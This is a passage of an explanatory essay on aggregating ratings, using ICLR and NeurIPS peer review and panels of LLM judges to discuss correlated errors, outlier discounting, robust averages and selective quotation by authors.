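| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Unanimous agreement was still informative, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when any model dissented, but a persuader who says "all nine agree" has much weaker evidence than it sounds.

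The comparison with the best single model is a weaker argument against voting than it seems, because Kohli needed the right answers to identify that model, and a judge facing a new case doesn't have them.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Most of the models in that study are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even more overlap among newer ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91 to 93% of the time on RewardBench, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

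Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors more independent without making its verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which made mistakes on different questions. This raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number measures how much the mean error varies, and doesn't by itself predict how often a majority will be right.

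Asking one model the same question several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested juries of this kind and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. For the smallest model, accuracy went from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. These figures don't fit independent votes, since a model that is right less than half the time should get worse as independent votes are added, falling to about 0.43 with five. The paper's predictions of jury accuracy are better evidence against independence. On two datasets, predictions that assumed independence typically missed by 0.08 to 0.09, while those that allowed for correlation missed by less than 0.01.

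Even a panel of the strongest available judges may be barely more accurate than the best single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used 16 small models as judges to check other models' answers against a reference. It then tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five most accurate judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. With 64,824 judgments, the standard error is about 0.12 points, so the gain could easily be chance, especially since this panel was selected as the best of ten.

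Correlated errors should lower a judge's confidence in the average, but they don't show which way the average is wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a method that used a small set of trusted examples to choose between plain majority voting and rules that adjust for shared mistakes. On eight new datasets on factual accuracy, it chose majority voting every time. A judge who learns that nine correlated votes carry only about as much information as two independent ones should still usually side with the majority, but be much more willing to change their mind if they hear a good objection.

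Human raters may be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favors the humans because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer, which rules out cases where most of them were wrong together. Annotators labelling sentences also differ from specialists reviewing a paper in a field they share. Four conference reviewers whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.5 independent ones. In the weighting model, the careful area chair, whose standard error is 1, should stop deferring once the correlation exceeds about 0.26.

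### The same score in different fields

Scores must also share a common scale before a judge can compare their average with a cut-off or with the averages of other papers. Xu and colleagues put six years of ICLR scores on one scale and estimated, for each research topic, the mean score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. The lowest threshold was 4.94, for papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. The highest was 5.75, for papers on activation functions, a basic component of neural networks.

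On that scale, the running example's mean of 5.75 would give the paper about an even chance of acceptance if it concerns activation functions and a considerably better chance if it concerns chain-of-thought reasoning. These two topics are extremes, and the usual difference is smaller. Among 47 topics at a score of about 5.0 in 2026, acceptance rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by 15 percentage points.

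Xu and colleagues tested some obvious explanations. If expert reviewers were stricter, topics with high thresholds should have had more confident reviewers, but the study found no such relationship. If growth had brought in mostly weak papers, the fastest-growing areas might have seen the largest falls in their acceptance rates, but they did not. Neither test is decisive, since confidence is a poor measure of expertise and a growing field may attract good newcomers too.

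Judges should compare a paper's average with those of papers on similar topics before comparing it with the whole conference. They would still be deferring to the average, but correcting for harsh or generous reviewers. Judges could also use this correction to hide favouritism, because ICLR publishes no conversion between topics that anyone could use to check it.

### Would another committee have agreed?

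An average score given to two decimal places can still be unreliable. NeurIPS measured this in 2021 by sending 882 papers, about a tenth of its submissions, to two committees. Each had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and neither knew about the experiment. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

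The two committees disagreed more often about accepted papers. Each would have rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted, but would have accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. The conference rejects most papers, and the committees could easily agree on many of those.

Some of the disagreement between the two decisions may be an artifact of how authors replied. They received both sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only on the copy with the higher average.

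The experiment compared whole committees, including their chairs, so the 23% reflects the chairs' inconsistency as well as the reviewers' and doesn't show that area chairs would do better by trusting themselves. It does show that a paper at 5.75 differs little from one at 6. When the organisers surveyed area chairs and senior area chairs about papers with split decisions, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper on which there was no real disagreement. For papers like these, agonising over the decision may not make it much more accurate, and following the average is at least quick and hard for the chair to manipulate.

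Perfectly repeatable scores could still measure the wrong thing. Lab Manager reported that a study in *eLife* by Ferric Fang and colleagues found that funding the grants with NIH's top scores worked essentially no better than handing out the money at random. Researchers can only measure the output of funded projects, so this is mainly evidence that scores don't separate very good applications from good ones. It gives a funder no reason to prefer an application that the panel thought was poor.

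### Do scientists want to fund by the mean?

Even if every rating is sound, the mean leaves out how much the ratings vary. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants would use that information. Each researcher ranked sets of four real but anonymous projects for funding. Every project came with 30 invented reviewer scores whose mean and spread varied separately, and the researchers saw both figures.

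The mean mattered most by far. Raising it by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. Still, the researchers preferred projects whose scores varied more, and would accept a mean 0.1 points worse for one more unit of variance. This preference was stronger among those whose own work was closer to the project.

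The researchers did not particularly favor projects that split reviewers, and they gave low and high scores roughly equal weight. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of grant scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed on average, or 10% when they used the preferences of the researchers closest to the subject.

These are stated preferences about invented scores, and only a minority of the invited scientists responded. Nobody followed the projects to see whether the controversial ones produced better science. The findings support adjusting the mean slightly rather than abandoning it.

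The reason reviewers disagree also matters. If the exchange rate carried over to ICLR's scale, ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, which have a variance of about 4.25, would earn a bonus of roughly 0.4 points over four identical ratings with the same average, enough to lift the paper above 6. A bonus might make sense if the reviewers disagreed about whether a bold idea would work, but here one of them says the proof is broken, and it would be wrong to reward the paper for that.

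### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A judge worried about one extreme rating might use the median, which is the middle value, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. With four ratings, the two are equal because both average the middle two. In the running example, both are 6, so the paper reaches the usual level for acceptance without anyone changing their mind.

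| Ratings | Change | Mean | Median and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 6, 8 | None | 5.75 | 6 |
| 1, 6, 6, 8 | The critic becomes harsher | 5.25 | 6 |
| 5, 6, 6, 8 | The critic softens | 6.25 | 6 |
| 3, 6, 6, 10 | The strongest supporter goes higher | 6.25 | 6 |
| 3, 6, 8, 8 | A lukewarm supporter becomes keen | 6.25 | 7 |
| 3, 5, 6, 8 | A lukewarm supporter cools | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The mean uses every rating, so any reviewer can move it, including one who exaggerates to get their way. The median and trimmed mean count the 3 only as below the middle and the 8 only as above it, which protects the judge from a reviewer who gives a 1 out of spite or a 10 out of friendship. But this also gives the two lukewarm reviewers more influence. Persuading one of them to go from 6 to 8 raises the mean by half a point and the median by a whole point.

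A robust summary like the median is also somewhat less accurate than the mean when the ratings are honest. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of four independent ratings has a variance about 19% larger than the mean's, as if the judge had 3.4 reviewers instead of 4.

More seriously, the median and the trimmed mean discount outlying scores whether the reviewer was careless or perceptive. On this paper, they give no weight to the low score from the only reviewer who reported a gap in the proof. The mean does little better, because it reduces the claim that the main result is unproved to a lower score, which one enthusiastic reviewer can offset.

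### When to overrule the average

Meehl's table predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. A broken leg justifies ignoring the table because it is easy to verify, the table leaves it out, and it settles whether the professor will go. A judge can apply much the same test to ratings, and overrule the average when someone has identified a specific fault that would change the decision, the other ratings don't already account for it, and somebody competent has checked it.

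"The novelty is limited" fails this test. Other reviewers have presumably considered the paper's novelty too, and the chair cannot prove any of them wrong. ICLR's organisers regard significance as largely a matter of taste, and on such matters the average of four opinions is usually a better guide than a fifth opinion. "The third step of the main proof assumes what it sets out to prove" is different, because a mathematician can check that step.

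The area chair in the running example should therefore begin by asking the three supporters whether they checked the disputed step. If they did, and can explain why it holds, their ratings already reflect the objection and the chair can safely go by the average. If they didn't, their ratings of 6, 6 and 8 give no evidence about the step, and the chair has only the fourth reviewer's opinion on it. The chair should then work through the step or find someone who can. A real gap that the authors can't repair is enough to reject the paper at its average of 5.75, and would be enough even if the average were 7.

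The same standard should apply to a chair who wants to accept a paper despite poor scores. The chair can discount a hostile reviewer's rating if, for example, the reviewer complains that an experiment is missing and the chair can point to it in the paper, but not just because the review seems unfair.

A persuader can easily invent a specific but false objection, so checking an objection matters more than how detailed it is. If nobody has time to check it, the judge is better off staying with the average, but with less confidence. An AI arbiter that can overturn a majority of other models needs to follow the same rule.

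The organisers of the NeurIPS experiment used a similar rule. They accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. Under this rule, they accepted 92 papers they would otherwise have rejected, and rejected four that one committee had accepted. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were accepted after meeting conditions that both committees had set. So such objections can be decisive but are uncommon, and even experts who have found the same flaw may disagree about how serious it is.

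A conference could easily meet Meehl's demand to keep count of the exceptions. It could give a second area chair a sample of the papers on which the first chair overruled the average, with the objection to each paper but without the scores or the first chair's decision. If second chairs often failed to confirm the objections, the conference would have good reason to make its chairs follow the average more closely.

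## Discrediting the outlying rating

A persuader who has no decisive fact to offer can try to convince the judge to give one rating less weight or none, without challenging the judge's trust in averages. For the paper rated 3, 6, 6 and 8, the obvious target is the 3 for someone who wants the paper accepted and the 8 for someone who wants it rejected.

A judge might discount a rating because someone has shown an error in the review. The judge might doubt the reviewer's competence or motive, perhaps because the reviewer works in another field or competes with the authors. Or the judge might discount the rating only because it is far from the others.

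The best ground for discrediting an outlying rating is a demonstrated error in the review, because it removes the reason for the score. Doubts about competence or motive justify putting less trust in the reviewer's unsupported opinions, but they have no bearing on a claim that anyone can check, such as a rival's claim that a proof has a gap. Distance from the other ratings is the weakest ground and the easiest to cite, since the judge can see it without reading anything. A letter to the area chair can combine these grounds ("Reviewer 2, who seems new to this area and disagrees with everyone else, misreads our proof"), and a hurried chair may not notice that only the alleged misreading, if true, would be enough to discredit the score.

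### What removing a rating does to the mean

If the judge drops one of n ratings, r, the total falls by r and the divisor falls by one, which works out as:

change from dropping r = (mean − r) / (n − 1)

If the reviewer instead changes the rating by d, the divisor stays the same:

change from moving a rating by d = d / n

Dropping the 3 therefore raises the mean by 2.75 / 3, or about 0.92, from 5.75 to 6.67. Persuading the critical reviewer to change the 3 to a 5 raises the mean by only 0.5, to 6.25.

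A judge who is reluctant to discard a review can still give it less weight. If the 3 has weight v and each other rating has weight 1, the mean becomes (20 + 3v) / (3 + v).

| What happens to the 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives it full weight | 5.75 | 6 |
| The judge gives it two-thirds weight | 6.00 | 6 |
| The judge gives it half weight | 6.14 | 6 |
| The reviewer raises it to 5 | 6.25 | 6 |
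| The reviewer raises it to 6 | 6.50 | 6 |
| The judge drops it | 6.67 | 6 |

If a judge reduces the critical reviewer's weight by just a third, the mean rises to 6, the usual level for acceptance. So the authors need to show only that the reviewer deserves somewhat less weight than the others, not that the reviewer is hopeless.

Ordinary rebuttals seldom move a mean that far. According to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), the paper's mean score didn't change after 41% of the 2,273 rebuttals at CHI 2020, a conference on human–computer interaction. It moved by half a point or more after 8% of them, and by a full point or more after only six rebuttals. The comparison is rough because CHI and ICLR use different scales.

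An opponent of the paper can use the same arithmetic, since dropping the 8 lowers the mean to 5. Dropping a rating gains much less on a large panel. In the invented grant panel of 25, dropping the single 6 would improve the mean by just 0.12, from 3.08 to 2.96.

In the running example, discrediting the 3 would not sway a judge who goes by the median, because the median is 6 with or without it. But that depends on the two middle ratings being equal. Ratings of 3, 5, 7 and 8 also have a median of 6, and dropping the 3 would raise it to 7.

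### An argument that counts the majority twice

When the authors have nothing but distance to go on, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One reviewer's rating is far from the other three.
2. A reviewer whose rating is far from the rest is unreliable.
3. A judge should ignore unreliable ratings.
4. So the judge should go by the other three ratings, which average 6.67.

The first premise is true. The other two are plausible only if "unreliable" changes its meaning between them. In the second it has to mean "probably wrong about this paper", which may well be true, and in the third it has to mean "uninformative", since that is the only good reason to ignore a rating completely. Outlying ratings can easily be wrong in most such disagreements and still be informative.

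The argument also counts the majority twice. The three favourable ratings already raise the mean from 3 to 5.75. A judge who then cites them as grounds for throwing out the 3 gives them more weight without having learned anything new about the paper or the reviewer.

Once the 3 is removed, the 8 is the outlier among 6, 6 and 8. Applying the rule again removes it too, leaving a mean of 6. Authors who stop after removing the 3 are choosing which outlier to remove. A judge who applied the rule consistently would never learn anything from a minority rating.

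Judges may already be inclined to discount an outlying rating. *Combining advice* (Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, 2004) found that people who saw a small set of opinions only once tended to discount an extreme one. In the main study, where people learned from feedback how accurate the opinions were, feedback easily strengthened this tendency but was less effective at undoing it. These people were combining advice, not judging papers, but if area chairs are similar, authors who attack an outlier are asking for something the chair was already half inclined to do.

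### When distance is evidence of error

One could reasonably reply that if reviewers are mostly competent and reached their views independently, the one who disagrees with three others is probably wrong, and is more likely than the others to have been careless.

Suppose a paper is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of being careful and a 20% chance of being careless. Careful reviewers are right 80% of the time, and careless ones might as well toss a coin. They work independently, and the judge cannot tell which kind is which. The probability that any one reviewer is right is then:

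0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Three reviewers call the paper sound and one calls it flawed. Each "sound" vote multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and the "flawed" vote cancels one of the "sound" votes. The odds come to 2.85², or about 8.1 to 1, which is an 89% probability that the paper is sound.

As for the dissenter, a reviewer who is wrong has a 38.5% chance of being careless (0.10 / 0.26), and one who is right has a 13.5% chance (0.10 / 0.74). Weighting these by the chance that the dissenter is wrong or right gives:

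0.89 × 0.385 + 0.11 × 0.135 = 0.36

The disagreement raises the chance that the dissenter is careless from 20% to 36%, but the dissenter is still probably careful. The 89% already takes this evidence of carelessness into account. If the judge throws out the dissent and counts only the three supporters, the odds become 23 to 1 and the judge is 96% sure that the paper is sound. The extra seven points come from counting the majority twice. The judge could justify them only by learning, from something other than the votes, that the dissenter had been careless.

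These figures hold only if the raters judged the paper independently. If the three supporters had all taken their opinion from one source, the paper would be as likely to be flawed as sound.

A simulation suggests that pulling outlying ratings toward the others, without learning anything new about the papers, can make selection worse. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a model to papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, defining a paper's quality as what its reviewers' judgments have in common. They then changed the simulated ratings the way real reviewers had changed theirs after rebuttal, mostly by raising low ones, but added no new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 62.8% to 59.6% for 2024 and from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025. About a third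 of the papers that moved onto the lists belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced.

The low ratings in this simulation rose instead of disappearing, so it isn't quite a test of discounting. Real rebuttals can also contain the information that the simulation left out. The result is still evidence against the view that a rating's distance from the others is enough to justify correcting it.

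### Three reviewers who might have given the 3

Suppose first that the critical reviewer is right and the gap in the proof is fatal. A judge who discounts the 3 because it is far from the other ratings will accept a paper whose main result is unproved, and the mean of 6.67 will make that decision look safe. In the invented example above, the ratings came without reasons, but this reviewer has pointed to a gap that the judge can check.

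Disagreement may even be a sign of demanding reviewers. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that, among published papers with exactly three reviewers, one reviewer stood apart from the other two more often when the reviewers' opinions were stronger on average. Standing apart here means expressing opinions more or less strongly than the others, not voting to reject, and papers with fatal flaws were presumably never in the data. The finding is therefore only a mild warning against treating a lone dissenter as a sign of bad reviewing.

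Now suppose the reviewer is harsh in general, and typically scores other papers two points below their co-reviewers. The judge should then read the 3 as roughly a 5, which gives a mean of 6.25. If the usual gap is one point, the 3 becomes a 4 and the mean is 6. Dropping the 3 would raise the mean too far in both cases. This correction doesn't count the majority twice, because the evidence of harshness comes from other papers. But a reviewer who has scored only a handful of papers may have had a bad batch, so the judge should correct by less than the observed gap. The reviewer may also be right about the proof, even if their scores are usually harsh.

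Finally, the reviewer may have a conflict of interest, such as a competing paper that this one would make obsolete. The judge then has good reason to remove the rating altogether, since nobody can say how much of the 3 is due to rivalry. But the judge should keep the objection and have somebody else check it, because a rival may have been the only reviewer motivated enough to read the whole proof. Conflicts can also inflate a score, so the judge should treat the 8 the same way if it came from a friend of the authors.

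The judge sees the same four numbers in every case, so the numbers cannot show which of these reviewers gave the 3.

### Why honest authors need the strategy too

Forbidding authors from criticising their reviewers would be simple but unfair. With four ratings, one careless reviewer can easily keep out a good paper, and often only the authors have both the knowledge and the motive to notice.

Many authors think they have had a reviewer who lacked expertise or wrote a poor review. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* reports that in surveys from the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2015, only 41% of authors agreed that their reviewers had sufficient expertise, and 44% agreed that their reviews were constructive and professional.

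Authors are hardly neutral about their reviews, though. The best record of their complaints comes from the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which let them flag reviews for specific problems. They complained most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject (ACL, 2023). This could be because bad reviews tend to be harsh or because authors dislike harsh reviews. Complaints about the same reviewer from different authors are somewhat better evidence. About 6.2% of ACL's reviewers received two or more flags, and 1.2% received three or more.

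### What happens when authors complain to the chair

Of the recorded cases, ACL's experiment comes closest to the pure strategy, because area chairs saw the authors' complaints and the reviewers did not. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues report in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (2023) that authors flagged 12.9% of all reviews. The most common complaint, against 5.4% of reviews, was that the reviewer had relied on a stock objection such as "not novel" or "too simple". Authors flagged 4.3% for showing no expertise, 3.6% because the score didn't match the text, and 1.7% for rudeness.

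Area chairs reported addressing flagged problems in at least 30.59% of submissions. The true figure may be higher, since the form was clumsy and some chairs may have acted without recording it. Rogers and colleagues thought many complaints didn't get a proper response, but also that many were not fully justified, judging by the chairs' comments. None of this shows how much chairs discounted a review after a complaint, or whether they would have discounted it anyway.

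Chairs at the same conference may also have considered the grounds for a low score. ACL asked reviewers to rate soundness and excitement separately. Of the papers that reached the main programme, 39% had one negative excitement score out of three, but only 11% had one negative soundness score. Chairs may have been more willing to overlook a low score for excitement than one for soundness. However, negative soundness scores were rarer to begin with, which could account for much of the difference.

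### What rebuttal studies measured

Ratings like 3, 6, 6 and 8 are common. Arbuzov and colleagues looked for papers with a lone low review, one at least two points below each of the others, when the others were within two points of each other. About three in ten ICLR papers that weren't withdrawn had one. In half of these, the critical reviewer later raised the score, and ICLR accepted 53% of those papers, compared with 19% of those whose critical reviewer kept the score.

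Reviewers presumably relent more often on better papers, and some may have changed their score after the decision was clear, so the gap doesn't measure how much a critic's relenting helps a paper. In the 19% of cases where the chair accepted a paper over a standing objection, some chairs may have discounted the reviewer and others may have found the objection minor, but we can't tell which from the scores.

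Rebuttal studies have looked at which replies go with higher scores. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collected the scores of 3,338 ICLR 2022 papers before and after rebuttal. Reviewers raised 17.95% of their scores overall, but only 2.82% when the authors didn't reply.

| Authors' reply | Share of reviewers who raised their score |
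|---|---|
| Most polite third | 33.5% |
| Least polite third | 13.5% |
| Longest third | 36.4% |
| Shortest third | 9.3% |
| Cites references | 28.5% |
| Cites none | 19.5% |
| Names another reviewer | 28.9% |
| Names no other reviewer | 21.0% |

The result for politeness is weak evidence that insulting a reviewer backfires, because Huang and colleagues ranked replies by their number of polite and positive phrases, and a long reply has room for more of them. Length was associated with an even larger difference, so the apparent effect of politeness may be due to effort. Authors also find it easier to be polite, and more worthwhile to write a long reply, when a reviewer seems persuadable.

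Naming another reviewer might be meant to isolate the critic ("Reviewer 3 found the proof clear") or just to direct the reader to an answer elsewhere on the page. Huang and colleagues counted the names without separating the two uses.

They did not measure attacks on a reviewer's competence. They also measured whether the reviewer relented, which is the wrong outcome for this purpose. An author who tells the area chair that a reviewer is not competent to judge the paper may annoy the reviewer, gain no points, and still get the paper accepted.

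Later work has the same limitation. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in rebuttals from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Evidence-backed clarifications were associated with higher scores and vague defences with unchanged ones, but the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' average predicted changes better than any tactic. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), a study of an earlier ACL conference, found that the gap between a reviewer's score and the others' was the main predictor of change. Convincing, specific and polite replies mattered considerably less, and mostly for borderline papers. Outlying reviewers often move towards the others' scores, so authors can easily credit their own tactics for the change.

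A mismatch between a reviewer's text and score may be a better target than the score's distance from the other ratings. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to guess each ICLR reviewer's score from the text of the review alone. Reviewers later raised their score 31.9% of the time when the text read as more favourable than the score, and 8.3% of the time when it read as less favourable. Authors who can show that a reviewer's own words don't support a 3 can challenge it without relying on the other ratings, which avoids counting the majority twice.

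### Experiments on discredited sources

Psychologists have tested personal attacks more directly, though the judges were members of the public. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed 439 students and then 199 adults unfamiliar scientific claims, each from a named researcher. A sentence attacking the research or the researcher followed some of the claims. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale.

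| Attack | Change in support, students | Change in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this work | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in earlier work | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a weak university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

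Mentioning a conflict of interest did about as much damage as pointing out a flaw in the study, while attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that a persuader would do better to question the critic's motives than their ability.

More recent experiments suggest nearly the opposite. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the lone reviewer's. Participants read short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The articles varied in whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and had a vested interest. In all three samples, of 105 to 110 people each, belief in the original claim was higher when the dissenter came from another field, by 0.30 to 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A vested interest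 weakened the dissent among students, but had no significant effect on belief in the other two samples.

Participants in the third experiment also rated how trustworthy the dissenter was. They trusted dissenters with a vested interest less (3.96 versus 4.95), but this didn't make them believe the original claim any more. Discrediting a critic therefore doesn't necessarily restore belief in the claim the critic disputed.

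The two studies may disagree because Barnes and colleagues attacked the person who made a claim, while van Antwerpen and colleagues undermined someone who disputed it. Saying that colleagues think a scientist is sloppy is also gossip, whereas saying that she is a microbiologist commenting on ecology is a relevant fact. The vested interests in the later study were subtle, and participants noticed them less often than the mismatched fields. If these findings carry over to peer review, pointing out that a reviewer works in another area will probably help the authors more than calling the reviewer incompetent.

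It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to real judges, because the participants weren't experts, had no average rating to fall back on, and couldn't check the claims. No experiment found so far gives area chairs the same paper and reviews, with and without an attack on the dissenting reviewer, and records their decisions. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but without one, the size of the strategy's effect on real judges is unknown.

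### Answering the objection first

A judge can guard against unfair attacks on a reviewer, while still allowing fair ones, by requiring the authors to answer the objection before they discuss the reviewer. If they can show that the disputed step holds, the reviewer's competence no longer matters, and if they can't, discrediting the reviewer won't fix the proof. The exception is a review too vague to answer, but vagueness is itself a fault, and the chair can see it by reading the review.

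The judge should also let the dissenter reply. ACL's reviewers in 2023 never saw the complaints against them, so they couldn't correct a false one or concede a fair one. A dissenter who is asked may still not answer. Area chairs opened discussions on 2,901 papers that year, and in more than a quarter of them no reviewer responded. Silence isn't a concession, because a critic could think the original review was enough. Rogers and colleagues describe a strong paper that ACL rejected after an expert supporter stayed out of the discussion for that reason.

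The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* of ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share, require chairs to disclose what they discount. Chairs must consider whether each complaint is reasonable and state in the meta-review whether they took it into account or found it unjustified. They don't have to average the scores, and they can disregard a very bad review entirely if they post a notice saying so to the authors and the other chairs. When reviewers strongly disagree, the guidelines recommend asking them to discuss the specific point at issue. The reviewers don't have to reach agreement, as long as the chair understands why they disagree.

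These rules work best when a chair removes a rating openly. A chair who quietly counts the 3 at two-thirds of its normal weight may not realise there is anything to declare. A chair can catch this by imagining a review with the same faults but a score of 8, and asking whether they would still discount it.

A chair who removes a rating should try to replace it, because averaging the remaining three leaves only the paper's supporters. A new reviewer who gave a 5 would bring the mean to 6.25, and one who gave a 3 would put it back at 5.75. When ICLR 2022 added reviewers to 139 papers whose first reviews were too few or too far apart, the average rose for 73 of them, only slightly more than half, by Huang and colleagues' count.

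## Quoting supporters selectively and claiming consensus

Authors who can't discredit the critical reviewer can talk about the other three instead. Suppose the reviews of the paper rated 3, 6, 6 and 8 are out, and one of the reviewers who gave it a 6 then comments, "The main idea is elegant, but I share the doubt about the proof." The authors then tell the area chair that reviewers found the idea "elegant", the experiments "thorough" and the results "important", and that three of the four recommend acceptance.

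Every statement in this letter is true, but a chair who reads only the letter and the critical review will think that just one reviewer doubts the proof, when two do.

*Selective quotation* is quoting true statements chosen to make the whole record look more favourable than it is. A *consensus claim* is a statement that most raters agree, offered as a reason to agree. The letter uses both, and neither involves fabrication. The chair could confirm with a text search that a reviewer did write "elegant". The same search would have exposed the authors if they had quoted a reviewer as calling the proof "complete" when nobody had written that.

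Selective quotation is harder to tell apart from fair summary, since every summary leaves something out. A summary is fair if the missing material wouldn't change the reader's opinion much. Authors who quote a reviewer calling the idea elegant can fairly leave out a complaint about a mislabelled graph, but not the second half of the quoted sentence. One test is whether the reviewer would accept the quotation as an account of their view.

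A claim of consensus can mislead even when the count is right. Three reviewers recommend acceptance, but if the authors say that most reviewers are satisfied with the proof, they treat approval of the paper as approval of the proof. Two of those three reviewers haven't mentioned the proof, and the third doubts it.

### Why true quotations can persuade

A chair who looks up the quotations will find them all, which may make the letter seem more trustworthy. To find out what is missing, the chair has to read the rest of each review and the comments below it. If that takes five minutes per quotation, checking three quotations for each of 16 papers takes four hours.

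Quotations also supply reasons, which an average score lacks. An area chair has to justify a recommendation in writing, and a quoted sentence about an elegant idea and thorough experiments is already a good part of a short meta-review. The reasons may not need to be especially clever. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI models that judge answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the models' judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. If area chairs respond similarly, quoting the reviewers' own sensible remarks will be enough to influence them.

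Praise alone should hardly move a hurried chair, because the weighting model gives the chair's own opinion of the paper little weight compared with the mean score. The letter may help the authors more by giving the chair an excuse to skip the reviews, so that the second reviewer's doubt doesn't affect the decision.

### Counting the same supporters twice

The praise in the letter comes from reviewers whose scores are already in the mean. A chair who treats the letter as a fifth opinion, worth a 7, gets a new mean of (23 + 7) / 5, or exactly 6. A chair who counts each supporter once for the score and once for the quotation gets:

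(3 + 2 × 20) / 7 = 6.14

The paper would have the same mean if the chair gave the critical reviewer half weight. So the authors can gain as much as they would by partly discrediting the reviewer, without criticizing the reviewer at all.

A quotation deserves extra weight only if it adds information that isn't in the score. "I worked through the disputed step and it holds" would qualify, because a judge can't tell from an 8 whether the reviewer checked the proof. "The idea is elegant" probably wouldn't, since the reviewer presumably considered that when choosing the score.

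### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have an argument that selective quotation shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied it to sellers who know how good their product is. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made a similar argument about a salesperson who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. In both cases, a buyer who understands the seller's motives should assume that anything left out is unfavourable.

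Suppose the authors know how many of the three favourable reviewers checked the disputed step and found it sound, and can prove it by quoting them. Before reading the letter, the chair thinks the number is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three.

1. Authors with three endorsements quote them all, because silence could never make the chair believe in more than three.
2. A letter that doesn't mention endorsements therefore means none, one or two, which is one on average. Authors with two do better by quoting them.
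3. Silence now means none or one, or half an endorsement on average, so authors with one quote it too.
4. Only authors with none stay silent, and the chair knows it.

The authors' letter quotes reviewers praising the idea, the experiments and the results, but none saying that the disputed step holds. A sceptical chair should conclude that no reviewer said so. The step could still be right, since the reviewers may not have checked it, but the objection remains unanswered.

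The argument holds only if the chair knows what the authors want and what they could have quoted. The authors must also be able to quote good evidence easily but unable to fake it. And the chair must notice what the letter leaves out and lower their opinion accordingly.

A conference meets most of these conditions fairly well. Everyone knows that authors want acceptance, and the authors and the chair both have all the reviews. Authors sometimes have an innocent reason to leave things out, because of a length limit such as ICML's 5,000 characters, but they could still fit in one sentence on the main objection.

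A hurried chair doesn't meet the last condition. A chair can notice that nobody vouches for the disputed step only if they remember that it is disputed, which requires having read the critical review with some care. A chair who has only glanced at the scores and the letter sees three pieces of praise and doesn't notice that anything is missing.

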